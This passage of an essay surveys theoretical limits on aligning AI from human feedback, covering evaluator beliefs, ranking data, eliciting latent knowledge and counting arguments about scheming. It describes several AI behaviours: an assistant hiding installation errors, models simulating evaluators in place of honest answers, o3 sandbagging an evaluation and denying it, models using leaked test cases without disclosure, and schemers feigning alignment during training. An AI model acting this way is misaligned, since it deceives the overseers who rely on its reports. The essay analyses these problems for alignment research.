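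One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, and values an ordinary success at 10 and a success with suppressed errors at 6. The feedback reflects only the average, 8. Values of 0 and 16, respectively, would produce the same feedback, but a system that adopted them would suppress errors whenever it could.

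Standard training creates another problem by treating a person's reaction to the log as a reaction to the events themselves. If an installation fails and the assistant hides the errors, the log is empty, and a trusting evaluator may conclude that the assistant never tried to install the program. The assistant then learns to hide its failures. Lang, Foote and colleagues prove that when standard training selects a worse policy over the best one, the worse policy leads people to overestimate its performance more than the best policy would, gives up real performance to keep them from underestimating it, or does both.

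A correct model of the evaluator's beliefs helps training find the best policy. The researchers simulated four variations of two installation tasks, using an artificial evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Standard training never found the best policy, while training that took the beliefs into account found it in three of the four variations. In two variations, the feedback completely determined the returns, partly because the method assumed that returns are sums of rewards for individual states. Ambiguity remained in the other two, and the researchers attribute their one success there to luck.

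Nobody has an exact model of a real evaluator's beliefs. When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the returns, but people don't form beliefs about every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand is holding a ball. In an early experiment, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought that a simulated hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it. A developer who knew this could credit their approval to grasping, which is what the evaluators meant to reward. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about different observations vary enough to cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

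Lang and Forré propose, but have not tested, building such belief models from pretrained models, which would make pretraining a source of side information about how people interpret what they see. Developers could check the inferred reward by showing evaluators the complete record of some runs, including the suppressed errors, and seeing whether their new judgments match it. This works only if the evaluators can understand the record. Lang and Forré point out that a person may see an entire proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

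### Instructions with two readings

Developers increasingly have language models label data according to written instructions, which may have more than one reading. In an example from *NL-PAC*, a model is told to label comments as toxic or safe. The comment "That was a brilliant move, genius" is toxic if sarcastic attacks count and safe if only literal insults do. The model applies some reading, and its labels are the same whichever one the developer meant.

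If the two readings disagree about 20% of comments, no learner can guarantee an error rate below 10% under both. A learner that copies the labels makes no mistakes if the labelling model used the intended reading, but is wrong about 20% of comments if the model used the other. The theorem limits what anyone can guarantee without knowing the intended reading, but it doesn't determine how well a particular learner will do.

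The paper also describes how to estimate the floor from the number of inputs with more than one admissible label. A label is admissible if the labelling model gives it at least some minimum probability. If 200 out of 1,000 randomly chosen comments have more than one admissible label, the floor is at least 7.9% with 95% confidence, for a learner that has to allow for every way of choosing among the admissible labels. When an input has k admissible labels, the best strategy is to pick one of them at random, which gives a worst-case error rate of 1 − 1/k, or two thirds when there are three.

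In a test with the small language model Qwen 2.5-3B, one prompt produced a positive floor, but a paraphrase of it and prompts that stated an exact rule all produced a floor of zero. The measure therefore describes one model's uncertainty about one wording. It can also mix readings in a way that no person would, such as by counting sarcasm as toxic in one comment and safe in the next. Two consistent readings tested in the paper did not meet its condition for extending the floor to them. The two-world argument is sound, but this experiment doesn't show how often it applies to instructions as people understand them.

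Side information can easily break this tie. The developer can add a sentence about sarcasm or label a few sarcastic comments. A pretrained model might also guess the intended reading from how moderation rules usually treat sarcasm, and it will be right if the developer follows that custom. The developer can check the guess by looking at how the model labels sarcastic comments, but only after someone notices that the readings differ on sarcasm. A measured floor of zero doesn't guarantee that the guess is right, because the labelling model may give almost no probability to the reading the developer intended.

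### Rankings that leave out how much better

A comparison shows which answer is better but not by how much. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show that even unlimited, error-free rankings can't always make up for this. They treat training as learning which of a model's existing strategies to use for which questions.

In a case adapted from one of their examples, a model has to use a single strategy, A, B or C, for three questions. A is best on the first two questions and B on the third, while C always comes second. On each question, the best strategy is worth 1 and the worst 0. If second place is worth 0.9, C has the highest total, 2.7, compared with 2 for A and 1 for B. If second place is worth only 0.1, C totals 0.3 and A is best. The rankings are the same in both cases. In this example, standard training from human feedback amounts to giving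 2 points for first place and 1 for second, so it selects A in both cases.

Rankings would be enough if the model could choose a strategy for each question separately, because it could then use A twice and B once. They can fall short when the model can't tell in advance which strategy suits which question. Zhao and colleagues prove that if there are far more possible questions than strategies or internal categories for sorting the questions, every training method that uses only rankings does badly on some objective. On that objective, its result is worse than the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least in proportion to √m, where m is the number of strategies.

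They suggest that reasoning models face this problem when they learn to backtrack (go back over their work and correct it). Backtracking makes an answer longer and is often unnecessary, but it sometimes prevents a mistake. In a test with 50 questions, Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human judge, usually preferred correct answers without backtracking to correct answers with it. A strategy that loses most comparisons of this kind could still be the best overall.

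*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives a simpler example. One model corrects a dangerous medical error, while another slightly improves the style of two other answers. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, though most people would prefer the first. The paper proves that no method relying only on comparisons of individual answers can always select the most preferred model.

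Mistakes in the rankings can help, because under the standard choice model, how often people pick the worse answer reveals how much worse it is. But this requires knowing how that frequency depends on the answers' values. Zhao and colleagues consider another model, in which people choose an answer worth u over one worth v with probability u/(u + v). Doubling the value of every answer to one question leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the choices can't reveal that the question matters twice as much. Whitfill and Slocum note that nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. The standard choice model would treat these two improvements as equally important.

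Developers can obtain the missing information by asking labellers for it. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay to get the better of two answers. These judgments took labellers about 6–10% longer than ordinary comparisons. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained only on comparisons. The labellers didn't spend real money, so the amounts may be inaccurate, but they evidently contain information that the comparisons lack. Zhao and colleagues cite a theorem showing that a small number of numerical ratings, growing with log² m, keeps the loss within a constant factor.

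A pretrained model can also supply some of this information, since it has probably learned that dangerous medical advice is worse than clumsy style. People can check its weighting of the two by saying whether they prefer the medical correction or both improvements in style. Unlike comparisons of single answers, this choice depends on how much each improvement is worth.

### Telling a cost from an error floor

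More feedback of the same kind can't lower an error floor, but it can make up for a limit that is only a cost. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a formula that contains both. A student uses n of a teacher's numerical labels to estimate a rule with d weights. The labels contain random noise of variance τ² and a systematic error whose average square is b. The student's average squared error is

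b + τ²d / (n − d − 1).

With b = 0.04, τ² = 1 and d = 10, the error is 0.14 after 111 labels and 0.05 after 1,011, but it never falls below 0.04. More labels reduce the error caused by noise, but not the systematic error. The labels depend only on the sum of the correct rule and the systematic error, so a learner can't use them to separate the two.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, which has the subtitle "Why the Gap Always Wins", presents a cost as if it were a floor. The paper considers two worlds whose rewards differ only in a share α of situations. After n queries, the gap between the learner and the best policy, in whichever world is worse for the learner, is at least

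(γ/4) exp(−nακ).

Here γ is the value lost by following the wrong world's best policy, and κ measures how much the labels differ between the worlds. If the labels in the affected situations pick a given action 60% of the time in one world and 40% in the other, κ is about 0.08. With α = 0.01, the bound shrinks by a factor of about 3,000 after 10,000 queries. The theorem therefore gives a permanent gap only if κ is zero.

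Gaikwad also shows that a learner can succeed if something flags the affected situations, which a shrinking lower bound alone doesn't prove. With the same numbers, a majority vote over about 230 labels from flagged situations reduces the expected gap to 1% of γ. Collecting that many labels takes about 23,000 situations in total.

However, the paper's description of the labels doesn't match its formula for κ. According to the description, the labels favour the truly better action 60% of the time in the first world and 40% of the time in the second. The paper's simulated setting has two actions, and the better one in the first world is the worse one in the second, so the labels favour the same action 60% of the time in both worlds. That makes κ zero and the gap permanent after all. Flagging the affected situations wouldn't help, because a flag doesn't show whether the labels are misleading.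 Somebody would have to find out by other means which action is better in some of those situations.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, derives both a cost and a floor from the limited attention that people give to comparisons. In this model, the logarithm of the odds that somebody chooses the first answer is

η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in value that careful thought would reveal, β is the attention the person gives to it, and η is a habit, such as favouring a familiar format. Suppose there is no such habit, β is known, and the first answer is either better or worse by 1. Determining which, with at most a 5% chance of error, takes at least 4 labels if β is 1, at least 325 if β is 0.1, and about 32,400 if β is 0.01. If β is zero, people choose at random in either case, and the cost becomes a floor.

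Nobody knows β and η for each comparison, and this creates a floor even when people pay attention. Suppose people choose answer A over answer B 62% of the time, which makes the logarithm of the odds about 0.5. A may be better by 0.5, if people pay full attention and have no habit. But A may also be worse by 1, if β is 0.5 and people have a habit of 1 in favour of A's format, because 0.5 × (−1) + 1 is also 0.5. Xing proves that any set of values can fit any choice frequencies in this way. An even split may mean that two answers are equally good or that people can't see an important difference between them.

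Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models, offer some evidence for the model. If each language model had a single score that determined how often it won, the margins between any three would have to be consistent. Xing found more inconsistency than chance would explain (p = 0.008). Uneven attention could produce this inconsistency, but so could combining votes from many people on many questions.

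Xing suggests that measurements such as response times could help separate value from attention. Developers could also give some evaluators more time or point out relevant evidence, then see whether their choices change. If an even split becomes lopsided, the evaluators had probably overlooked something. If it stays even, the answers may be equally good, or the evaluators may still not see the difference.

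## Limits that depend on the learner's bias: values, mistakes and honest answers

In Xing's model, choices alone can't separate what people value from how carefully they choose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the same problem affects all behaviour, and that it remains even for an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every possible situation. That observer has no further behaviour to learn from, so their conclusions about the person's values depend on their own inductive bias.

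### What people want and how well they pursue it

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two functions. The reward, R, represents what the person wants. The planner, p, turns a reward into behaviour, and it includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The person's behaviour is then

π = p(R),

where π gives the action the person takes in each situation. The observer knows π and has to work out R.

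Suppose somebody chooses tea over coffee every morning. At least three pairs of reward and planner explain this.

| Reward | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tea 1, coffee 0 | Picks the highest reward | Tea |
| Tea 0, coffee 1 | Picks the lowest reward | Tea |
| Tea 0, coffee 0 | Always picks tea | Tea |

An AI system that adopted the first reward would serve this person tea. With the second it would serve coffee, and with the third it would have no reason to serve anything.

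Behaviour alone can't rule out any reward, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

Watching the person in new situations doesn't help. The walker's choice when a shorter street opened revealed whether they liked the park only if they were choosing what they wanted. Someone who always picks the worst option would do so on every street. Asking doesn't help either, because speech is also behaviour, and a person with this planner would give false answers about what they like.

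The possible loss is large. Suppose an AI system has to choose between two actions, worth 1 and −1 to the person, and can't tell which is which. The wrong action loses 2 compared with the right one, and tossing a coin loses 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the system does, there is a reward under which it loses at least half of the most it could lose.

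### Why simplicity does not settle it

The usual way around a no-free-lunch theorem is to assume that targets with short descriptions are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this assumption isn't enough here. They measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs both.

Suppose the shortest program for the intended planner and reward, which together describe what the person really wants and how they fall short, takes 1,000,000 bits. Adding perhaps 50 bits of instructions to apply the planner to the reward produces a program for the person's behaviour. Another 50 bits can turn that program into a planner that ignores its reward. The explanation that the person wants nothing therefore takes at most 1,000,100 bits, and fewer if a shorter program computes the behaviour. A similar argument applies to the explanation that the person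 wants only to do whatever they actually do.

However, these explanations could still be slightly longer than the intended one, and a small difference in length may be enough to make them much less likely. Under the standard weighting, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a 100-bit disadvantage makes it about 10³⁰ times less likely. If human behaviour comes from a mind pursuing goals, the shortest program for it might compute those goals and how the mind plans for them. A preference for simplicity would then favour the intended pair over the explanation in which the person wants nothing.

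Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the intended pair to be considerably longer than the alternatives, and they conjecture that it is. They point out that it has to contain the exact size of every bias and account for details such as why an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. This argument is weak, because any program that predicts behaviour has to reproduce the effects of those biases. Their better argument is that the intended pair also has to specify which actions count as mistakes, which a program that only predicts behaviour can leave out.

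The tea drinker who wants coffee is a harder problem for simplicity, and this problem doesn't depend on the conjecture. Every intended pair of a planner and a reward R has a mirror image, which combines the reward −R with a planner that treats each reward as its negative. "Pick the lowest" takes about as many symbols as "pick the highest", so the two pairs have nearly the same length. But an AI system that adopted the mirror image would aim for the opposite of what the person wants.

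The lengths also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the intended pair has the shortest program, but they would already have to know which pair was intended.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot test

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning people's values is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. The paper calls these normative assumptions, which are about the reward or the planner and which nobody can derive from observation alone. One is that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want, which rules out the mirror image.

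*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested such assumptions on simulated people who moved through small mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were perfectly rational, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or biased in other ways, and half of the 12 types also chose partly at random. A neural network learned the planner and the rewards together from 8,000 examples of a simulated person's behaviour.

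The researchers built in the assumption that demonstrators are nearly rational by first training the network to imitate a perfectly rational agent and then letting it adapt. Acting on the rewards the network inferred earned an average of 86.4% of the maximum reward with this initial training and 2.6% without it.

When the demonstrator was perfectly rational, choosing the network that better predicted its actions would have meant choosing the one that inferred much worse rewards. The network without the starting point predicted 72.4% of the actions in mazes with rearranged walls, compared with 63.6% for the network with it. But the rewards inferred without the starting point earned only 2.6% of the maximum, compared with 88.5% with it.

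An assumption can also be too strong. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact model of a rational planner, the inferred rewards achieved 98.1% of the maximum when the demonstrator was rational, but 8.7% when an otherwise rational demonstrator chose partly at random.

In another version, the researchers told the network the true rewards in 7,000 of the 8,000 tasks. It learned the planner from these and inferred the remaining rewards, which earned 89.5% on average. With real people, somebody would have to specify what those people wanted in the 7,000 tasks, which would again be an assumption about their values. Both versions also assume that a demonstrator has the same biases in every task, which Shah and colleagues consider a strong assumption for people.

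Knowledge of human psychology could narrow the possibilities further. If brain research shows that people compare options before choosing, this counts against a planner that ignores its reward. But suppose a smoker resolves to quit and then lights a cigarette. A complete account of the smoker's brain might include both the craving and the resolution, and explain why the smoker acted on the craving, but somebody would still have to decide which of the two was what the smoker wanted.

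So Armstrong and Mindermann are right that behaviour can't test these assumptions, since all the competing pairs predict the same behaviour. But that is little reason to doubt that people are better than chance at getting what they want, and developers can build that assumption in. A pretrained language model can probably also predict how people would interpret each other's actions. Developers who adopt those interpretations are making a normative assumption, but one most people already rely on. It gives no answer where the interpretations conflict, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently.

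### Answers that nobody can check

A similar ambiguity arises when people train a model to answer questions. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that protects a diamond by operating complicated machinery. The system predicts what a security camera will show for each plan it considers, and it carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. But some plans might let a thief replace the diamond with a perfect fake, and the video would look just as good. If the system predicts this video because it expects the replacement, it has information that the people watching lack. Eliciting latent knowledge means training a system to report what it believes, including about things that people can't check.

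The obvious method is to train the system on questions that people can answer confidently and hope that it also answers harder ones honestly. Two kinds of model would do equally well in this training. An honest model translates its own beliefs into human language. What Christiano and colleagues call a human simulator predicts what a human evaluator would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

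| What happened | Honest answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Evaluation simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief replaced it with a perfect fake | No | Yes |

If training includes only the first two situations, both models fit the labels equally well, as in the two-world argument. If the evaluators also make some mistakes in training, the simulator fits the labels better because it copies the mistakes.

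Better labels help only up to a point. Developers could ask somebody to stage thefts that deceive other people and then label the videos, since that person knows what happened. A model that simulated an ordinary viewer would give wrong answers in training. But a model that simulated an ideal viewer, who checks for every trick a human could think of, would still do well in training and would miss a trick that relied on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach the evaluators more physics, but training may give a model new knowledge faster than anyone can explain it to people.

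Christiano and colleagues therefore look for an inductive bias that favours the honest model. An evaluation simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas an honest model needs only a translation from its concepts to human ones. A penalty for complexity might favour honesty for this reason, and they count stopping training early as one such penalty. However, if the system's concepts are very different from ours, the translation could be more complex than the model of human reasoning.

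A penalty for computation has similar strengths and weaknesses. The honest model can reuse conclusions that the system reached when it predicted the video, while the simulator has to reason through the evidence as a person would. But in a very large system, finding and combining the relevant conclusions might take more work than simulating a person.

These counterexamples don't prove that honest models are impossible to train. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in every case, so they rejected any method that would fail in a single plausible one. They thought the problem might be solvable, and Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at about 50%. The Alignment Research Center, where the three worked, later published counterexamples to several further proposals.

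### Two theorems about evaluation simulators

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the model considers it the most probable answer. For example, a football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman gives an honest decision that isn't truthful. They call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every change of circumstances in a given set.

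Under some technical conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information to settle a question is provably honest about it exactly when it is truthful. Developers who can recognize true answers can therefore encourage honesty by rewarding those answers.

Theorem 5.1 concerns evaluators who sometimes can't. Let Y be the correct answer and E the answer the evaluator believes to be correct, and suppose training rewards the model for matching E. The evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, for some question in training and given what the model can observe,

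most probable value of E ≠ most probable value of Y.

Friedl and colleagues prove that every robustly capable agent is then dishonest and is an evaluation simulator.

For example, suppose the correct answer to a certain kind of question is always no, but the evaluator believes it is yes 80% of the time. A model earns the reward 80% of the time by answering yes and 20% of the time by answering no, so its best strategy is to answer yes even if it is certain that the answer is no. If the evaluator instead makes random mistakes 40% of the time, answering no earns the reward 60% of the time, and honesty is still the best strategy. As with the earlier error floors, the problem arises only when the evaluator is predictably wrong, not just noisy.

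Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances, and that the training method is "indifferent between robustly capable agents" in the training circumstances. Such a method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares a reward for correct answers with a reward for matching the evaluator. Both rewards favour the same behaviour in training. An agent that matches the evaluator in all circumstances therefore does perfectly in training, so an indifferent method may produce it.

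Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. The conclusion is therefore close to the premise. The evaluation simulator is one of the agents that do perfectly in training, so developers who can't rule out any of those agents can't rule it out either. The theorem gives no probability that training will produce an evaluation simulator.

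The paper's abstract claims more broadly that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. This doesn't follow from the theorem, because a method that judges only behaviour can still have an inductive bias. Suppose a method always produces the simplest agent that does perfectly in training. If that agent is honest, the method will produce an honest agent every time, even if the developers don't know this in advance.

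### Which of the premises hold

Theorem 5.1 applies to optimal agents, and the students in the weak-to-strong experiments were not optimal. An optimal student would have given its teacher's answer, mistakes included, whenever it could predict that answer, so it would have done no better than its teacher on those questions. But the students Goel and colleagues trained were often right where their teachers were wrong.

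Stopping training early can preserve such gains because learning the evaluator's mistakes may add little reward. If the evaluator is predictably wrong about 2% of the training questions, a model that answers every question correctly already gets 98% of the reward. Training may stop before the model learns to imitate the mistakes for the last 2%. But this protection weakens with more training, as it did for students that overfitted to their teachers.

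Both theorems also assume that the evaluator is wrong on some questions. A proof checker makes no mistakes, so a model that simulates one will judge every formal proof correctly. Most questions about the world have no comparable evaluator. Better training for human evaluators makes their mistakes rarer, but Theorem 5.2 requires only that some remain.

Another premise is that training judges the model only by its behaviour. If researchers could read a model's beliefs from its internal activity, they could reward answers that match those beliefs, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods for this. The experiments by Burns and colleagues give some reason for hope, because linear probes found correct answers in the internal activity of student models that still gave their teachers' wrong answers.

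However, a probe can have the same problem as the model. If researchers fit it only to questions that people can answer, it may pick up the model's prediction of what people believe instead of the model's own belief. Researchers might be able to tell the two apart by changing the model's internal activity and observing the effects. In the diamond example, the system uses its belief about the fake to predict the video, so changing that belief should change the prediction, while changing what it expects a viewer to believe should not. This test would be harder to apply to a language model, which also needs to represent people's beliefs to predict what they write.

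Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and the people questioning it describe the world with the same variables. Christiano and colleagues treat a mismatch between the model's concepts and people's concepts as a central difficulty. Honesty may therefore be harder to achieve, or even define, than the theorems suggest.

Theorem 5.2 would not apply to a training method with a reliable bias towards honesty. Such a bias is plausible, since reporting an answer that a model has already worked out may be easier than simulating somebody else's reasoning. But language models are good at predicting people, so simulating an evaluator may be easy for them too.

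Current training does not make models reliably honest. *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* cites two examples from 2025. OpenAI's model o3 strategically underperformed on a fictional preparedness evaluation and denied doing so when asked. In other tests, models exploited accidentally leaked information, such as test cases for programming problems, without disclosing it. Any bias towards honesty in these models must therefore have exceptions. But the examples don't show whether the models were simulating their evaluators, or how they would have behaved if all their training feedback had been correct, as Theorem 5.2 assumes.

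Researchers could test for such a bias more directly by training a model only on questions that its evaluators answer correctly, and then asking it questions that the evaluators would get wrong but whose answers the researchers know. Burns and colleagues came close to this when they trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, but their labels came from an answer key instead of from people whose mistakes the models had learned to predict. Even a better experiment could use only questions that somebody can answer.

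## Claims that values are too complex or aligned systems too rare

Some arguments that alignment is impossible would apply even if evaluators never made mistakes. One is that nobody can fully specify what counts as harm. Another is that safe systems are too rare for training to find, and a third is that human values take too many bits to convey.

### Can a specification capture all harm?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that a complete specification of harm is impossible. Let T be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let R be the specification, which may consist of written rules or of preferences that a model has learned. Young's theorem is

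I(T;R) < H(T).

By the definition of mutual information,

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R).

The last term can't be negative, so I(T;R) ≤ H(T) always holds. The two sides are equal when the specification settles every case, so the strict inequality just means that knowing the specification leaves some uncertainty about harm.

Young derives this from the premise that harm is external to the specification and so contains information that the specification lacks. But something can be external to a description without containing any information that the description lacks. If somebody tosses a coin and writes down the result, the coin is external to the note, but the note contains the full bit. The proof assumes that information is missing, which is what it was meant to prove. When explaining how to test the theorem, Young writes the inequality with ≤ instead of <.

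A second argument is that the word "harm" is ambiguous. If it is equally likely to mean physical injury, emotional distress or economic damage, its meaning has an entropy of log2 3, or about 1.6 bits. Young argues that this makes H(T) positive, and that I(T;R) must therefore be smaller than H(T). The coin is a counterexample to the second step, because its entropy is positive and the note still captures all of it. A developer can also remove the 1.6 bits by explaining which meaning applies, or that all three kinds of harm count.

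The claim is more convincing as a prediction about new situations. Young notes that ideas of harm change, as when people add emotional harm to robot rules that had covered only physical injury. Rules written today will probably leave some future cases open. If they do, the strict inequality is true, but the theorem doesn't show how many cases are open or how much they matter.

A gap in the specification also doesn't mean a system will do harm. Young proposes I(T;R)/H(T) as a measure of safety, with higher values for better-aligned systems. The table gives this ratio for four rules when half of all situations are harmful.

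| Rule | Harmful situations it misses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0% | 1 |
| Always wrong | 100% | 1 |
| Wrong about 5% of each kind | 5% | 0.71 |
| Flags all harmful situations and a fifth of the harmless ones | 0% | 0.61 |

The rule that is always wrong gets a perfect score, while the cautious rule in the last row gets the lowest score even though it misses nothing. Young recommends building systems that recognize their uncertainty and act cautiously. The last row shows that such a system could avoid harm without a complete specification.

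### How rare safe systems are

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that safe policies are a vanishingly small share of all possible policies. A policy with four yes-or-no inputs can face 16 situations. If it gives one of two outputs in each, there are 2¹⁶ (65,536) possible policies. Yao assumes that exactly one of them is safe. With ten inputs and the same assumption, the share is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸.

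Assuming a single safe policy is extreme. Suppose one of the two outputs is harmful in three of the 16 situations, and either output is acceptable in the other 13. Then 8,192 policies are safe, or one in eight. The share halves with each additional situation in which only one output is safe, so with 1,000 such situations it is 2 to the power −1,000. Safe policies could therefore be extremely rare even if there is more than one.

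**A small share means a small probability only if training selects policies without regard to safety.** Let s be the share of safe policies, and suppose training is w times as likely to produce any particular safe policy as any particular unsafe one. The probability of a safe result is

sw / (sw + 1 − s).

Suppose one policy in a million is safe, and the selection process is w times as likely to pick any given safe policy as any given unsafe one. The chance of picking a safe policy is then one in a million if w is 1, and 99.9% if w is a billion.

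In one of Yao's simulations, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. A single policy picked at random would usually fail, but someone who tested policies one by one would find an acceptable one after about 270 attempts on average.

Yao presents this simulation as support for a stronger theorem, that robustly safe neural networks have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of possible parameters. But a random sample would almost certainly contain no members of such a set. In the proof, Yao also wrongly claims that an arbitrarily small change to any safe network can push its safety margin below the required minimum. Yet Yao says that the margin changes continuously with the parameters, so if a network has a margin of 0.2 and needs only 0.1, all sufficiently similar networks are safe too, and together they take up some volume.

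Even a set with no volume can be easy to approach. For example, a standard procedure finds the one straight line that best fits a typical set of data points, although a line drawn at random will never be that one. Yao's theorem that training paths miss the safe set applies to "generic" paths, which are not aimed at it. A further theorem, that no finite amount of data can make a safe result likely, assumes a prior that gives safe policies exactly zero probability.

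Yao also argues that no feasible network could store all the rules of safe conduct, because laws, taboos and customs are numerous, arbitrary and hard to compress. Yao doesn't estimate how much space the rules would need or how much a network can hold. A million independent rules of 1,000 bits each would take up 125 megabytes. A model with 7.6 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up about 15 gigabytes, over a hundred times as much, though it needs most of that space for other things. A system could also look up rules it hadn't memorized, as people do. Elsewhere Yao calls safety "a highly compressible concept", which contradicts the storage argument.

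The rarity argument would be much stronger if rules were arbitrary and independent. If 1,000 safety rules had no connection with each other or with anything in the training data, training could satisfy them all only by chance, and that chance would be as small as the fraction of possible systems that satisfy them. But people have written about most laws and taboos, so a pretrained model can learn them from that writing. Rules about unprecedented situations are a more serious problem, unless they follow from principles the model has learned.

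### The dispute over counting arguments

A similar argument about rarity concerns an AI system's goals. A schemer is a system that behaves well in training so that it can later pursue goals of its own. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* describes a "counting argument" for expecting schemers. Almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to scheme, whereas a system that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. On this argument, there are "more" schemers, so other things being equal, training should produce one.

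Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn addition. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits, and 19,999 possible sums. Caballero and colleagues trained a network on only 992 of these pairs. Almost every function that fits those examples gets nearly all other pairs wrong, but the network learned to add pairs it had not seen.

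Specifying an arbitrary function of this kind takes about 1.4 billion bits, and the 992 answers supply at most about 14,000. The network succeeded because its inductive bias favours regular functions such as addition. Its success is also evidence against Yao's claim that developers can teach a rule safely only with comprehensive examples, which would require them to work out beforehand how the rule applies in every context.

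Belrose and Pope also describe an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fail on new examples. These networks had nearly perfect accuracy on their training data but less than 53% on new data, where guessing would give 50%. An ordinary network with very similar parameters reached 98.5%. So ordinary training found a solution that worked on new data, even though solutions that failed on it were nearby.

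Belrose and Pope argue that the underlying mistake is to give every possibility the same probability when one doesn't know which is more likely. The result depends on how one describes the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with the puzzle of how likely a random line across a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the line's two endpoints at random, 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random, and 1/2 if one picks a random radius and then a random point along it as the midpoint.

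Counting also ignores the selection process. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares these arguments to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare to have arisen by chance. In the discussion below *Counting arguments in AI safety*, its author points out that only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Evolution produces legs anyway because they are useful.

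In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's post, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger defends counting but argues that one should count programs instead of functions, because a simple function corresponds to many more programs than a complex one does. Suppose a memory holds 1,000 bits. A rule that takes 100 bits leaves 900 free, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings of the memory contain it. A table of the training answers that takes 600 bits leaves only 400 free, so 2⁴⁰⁰ settings contain it, and these include every way of answering other questions that fits in the memory. Counting programs correctly predicts that networks will learn the rule, so the addition example doesn't refute this kind of counting.

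It does not settle whether training favours schemers, however. Suppose that pointing to the intended goal takes k bits, given everything else the system knows, and that the reasoning needed for scheming takes c extra bits. If almost any other goal would lead to scheming and do equally well in training, the odds in favour of a schemer are roughly

2^(k − c) to 1.

With k = 30 and c = 10, a schemer is about a million times as likely as a system with the intended goal, but if the two values are swapped, it is about a million times less likely. Hubinger acknowledges that he has no airtight argument for deception being likely in neural networks. Belrose doubts that reasoning about random programs applies to neural networks at all. Carlsmith thinks many discussions of "simplicity" are too vague about what it means and how training selects for it.

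One side can argue that scheming might need few extra bits, because a very capable system would already be able to plan and to model its overseers. The other can argue that the intended goal might need few bits too, because a pretrained model already has concepts such as helpfulness. Belrose and Pope also reject the assumption that a system has a separate goal that could be swapped for another. In their view, the system learns patterns of behaviour from its data, and a goal is just a summary of those patterns.

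Belrose and Pope are right that the number of possible schemers doesn't determine the probability of getting one. But their own estimate of perhaps 0.1% or less needs more support than the addition example can give. A network that memorizes its training answers fails on new questions of the same kind, so a test exposes it. A schemer would pass the same test because it would want to pass. Belrose and Pope also argue that training disfavours schemers, partly because networks tend to learn functions that change gradually, while scheming requires a sudden change in behaviour in response to subtle cues. This evidence is relevant, but researchers don't understand these biases well enough to derive so low a figure from them.

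Training can select the wrong goal. A commenter on the post recounts an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which a system learned to play a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The system learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Placing the coin at random in just a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem. The system learned the intended goal, even though it could have learned many others from the new games.

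### How many bits human values take

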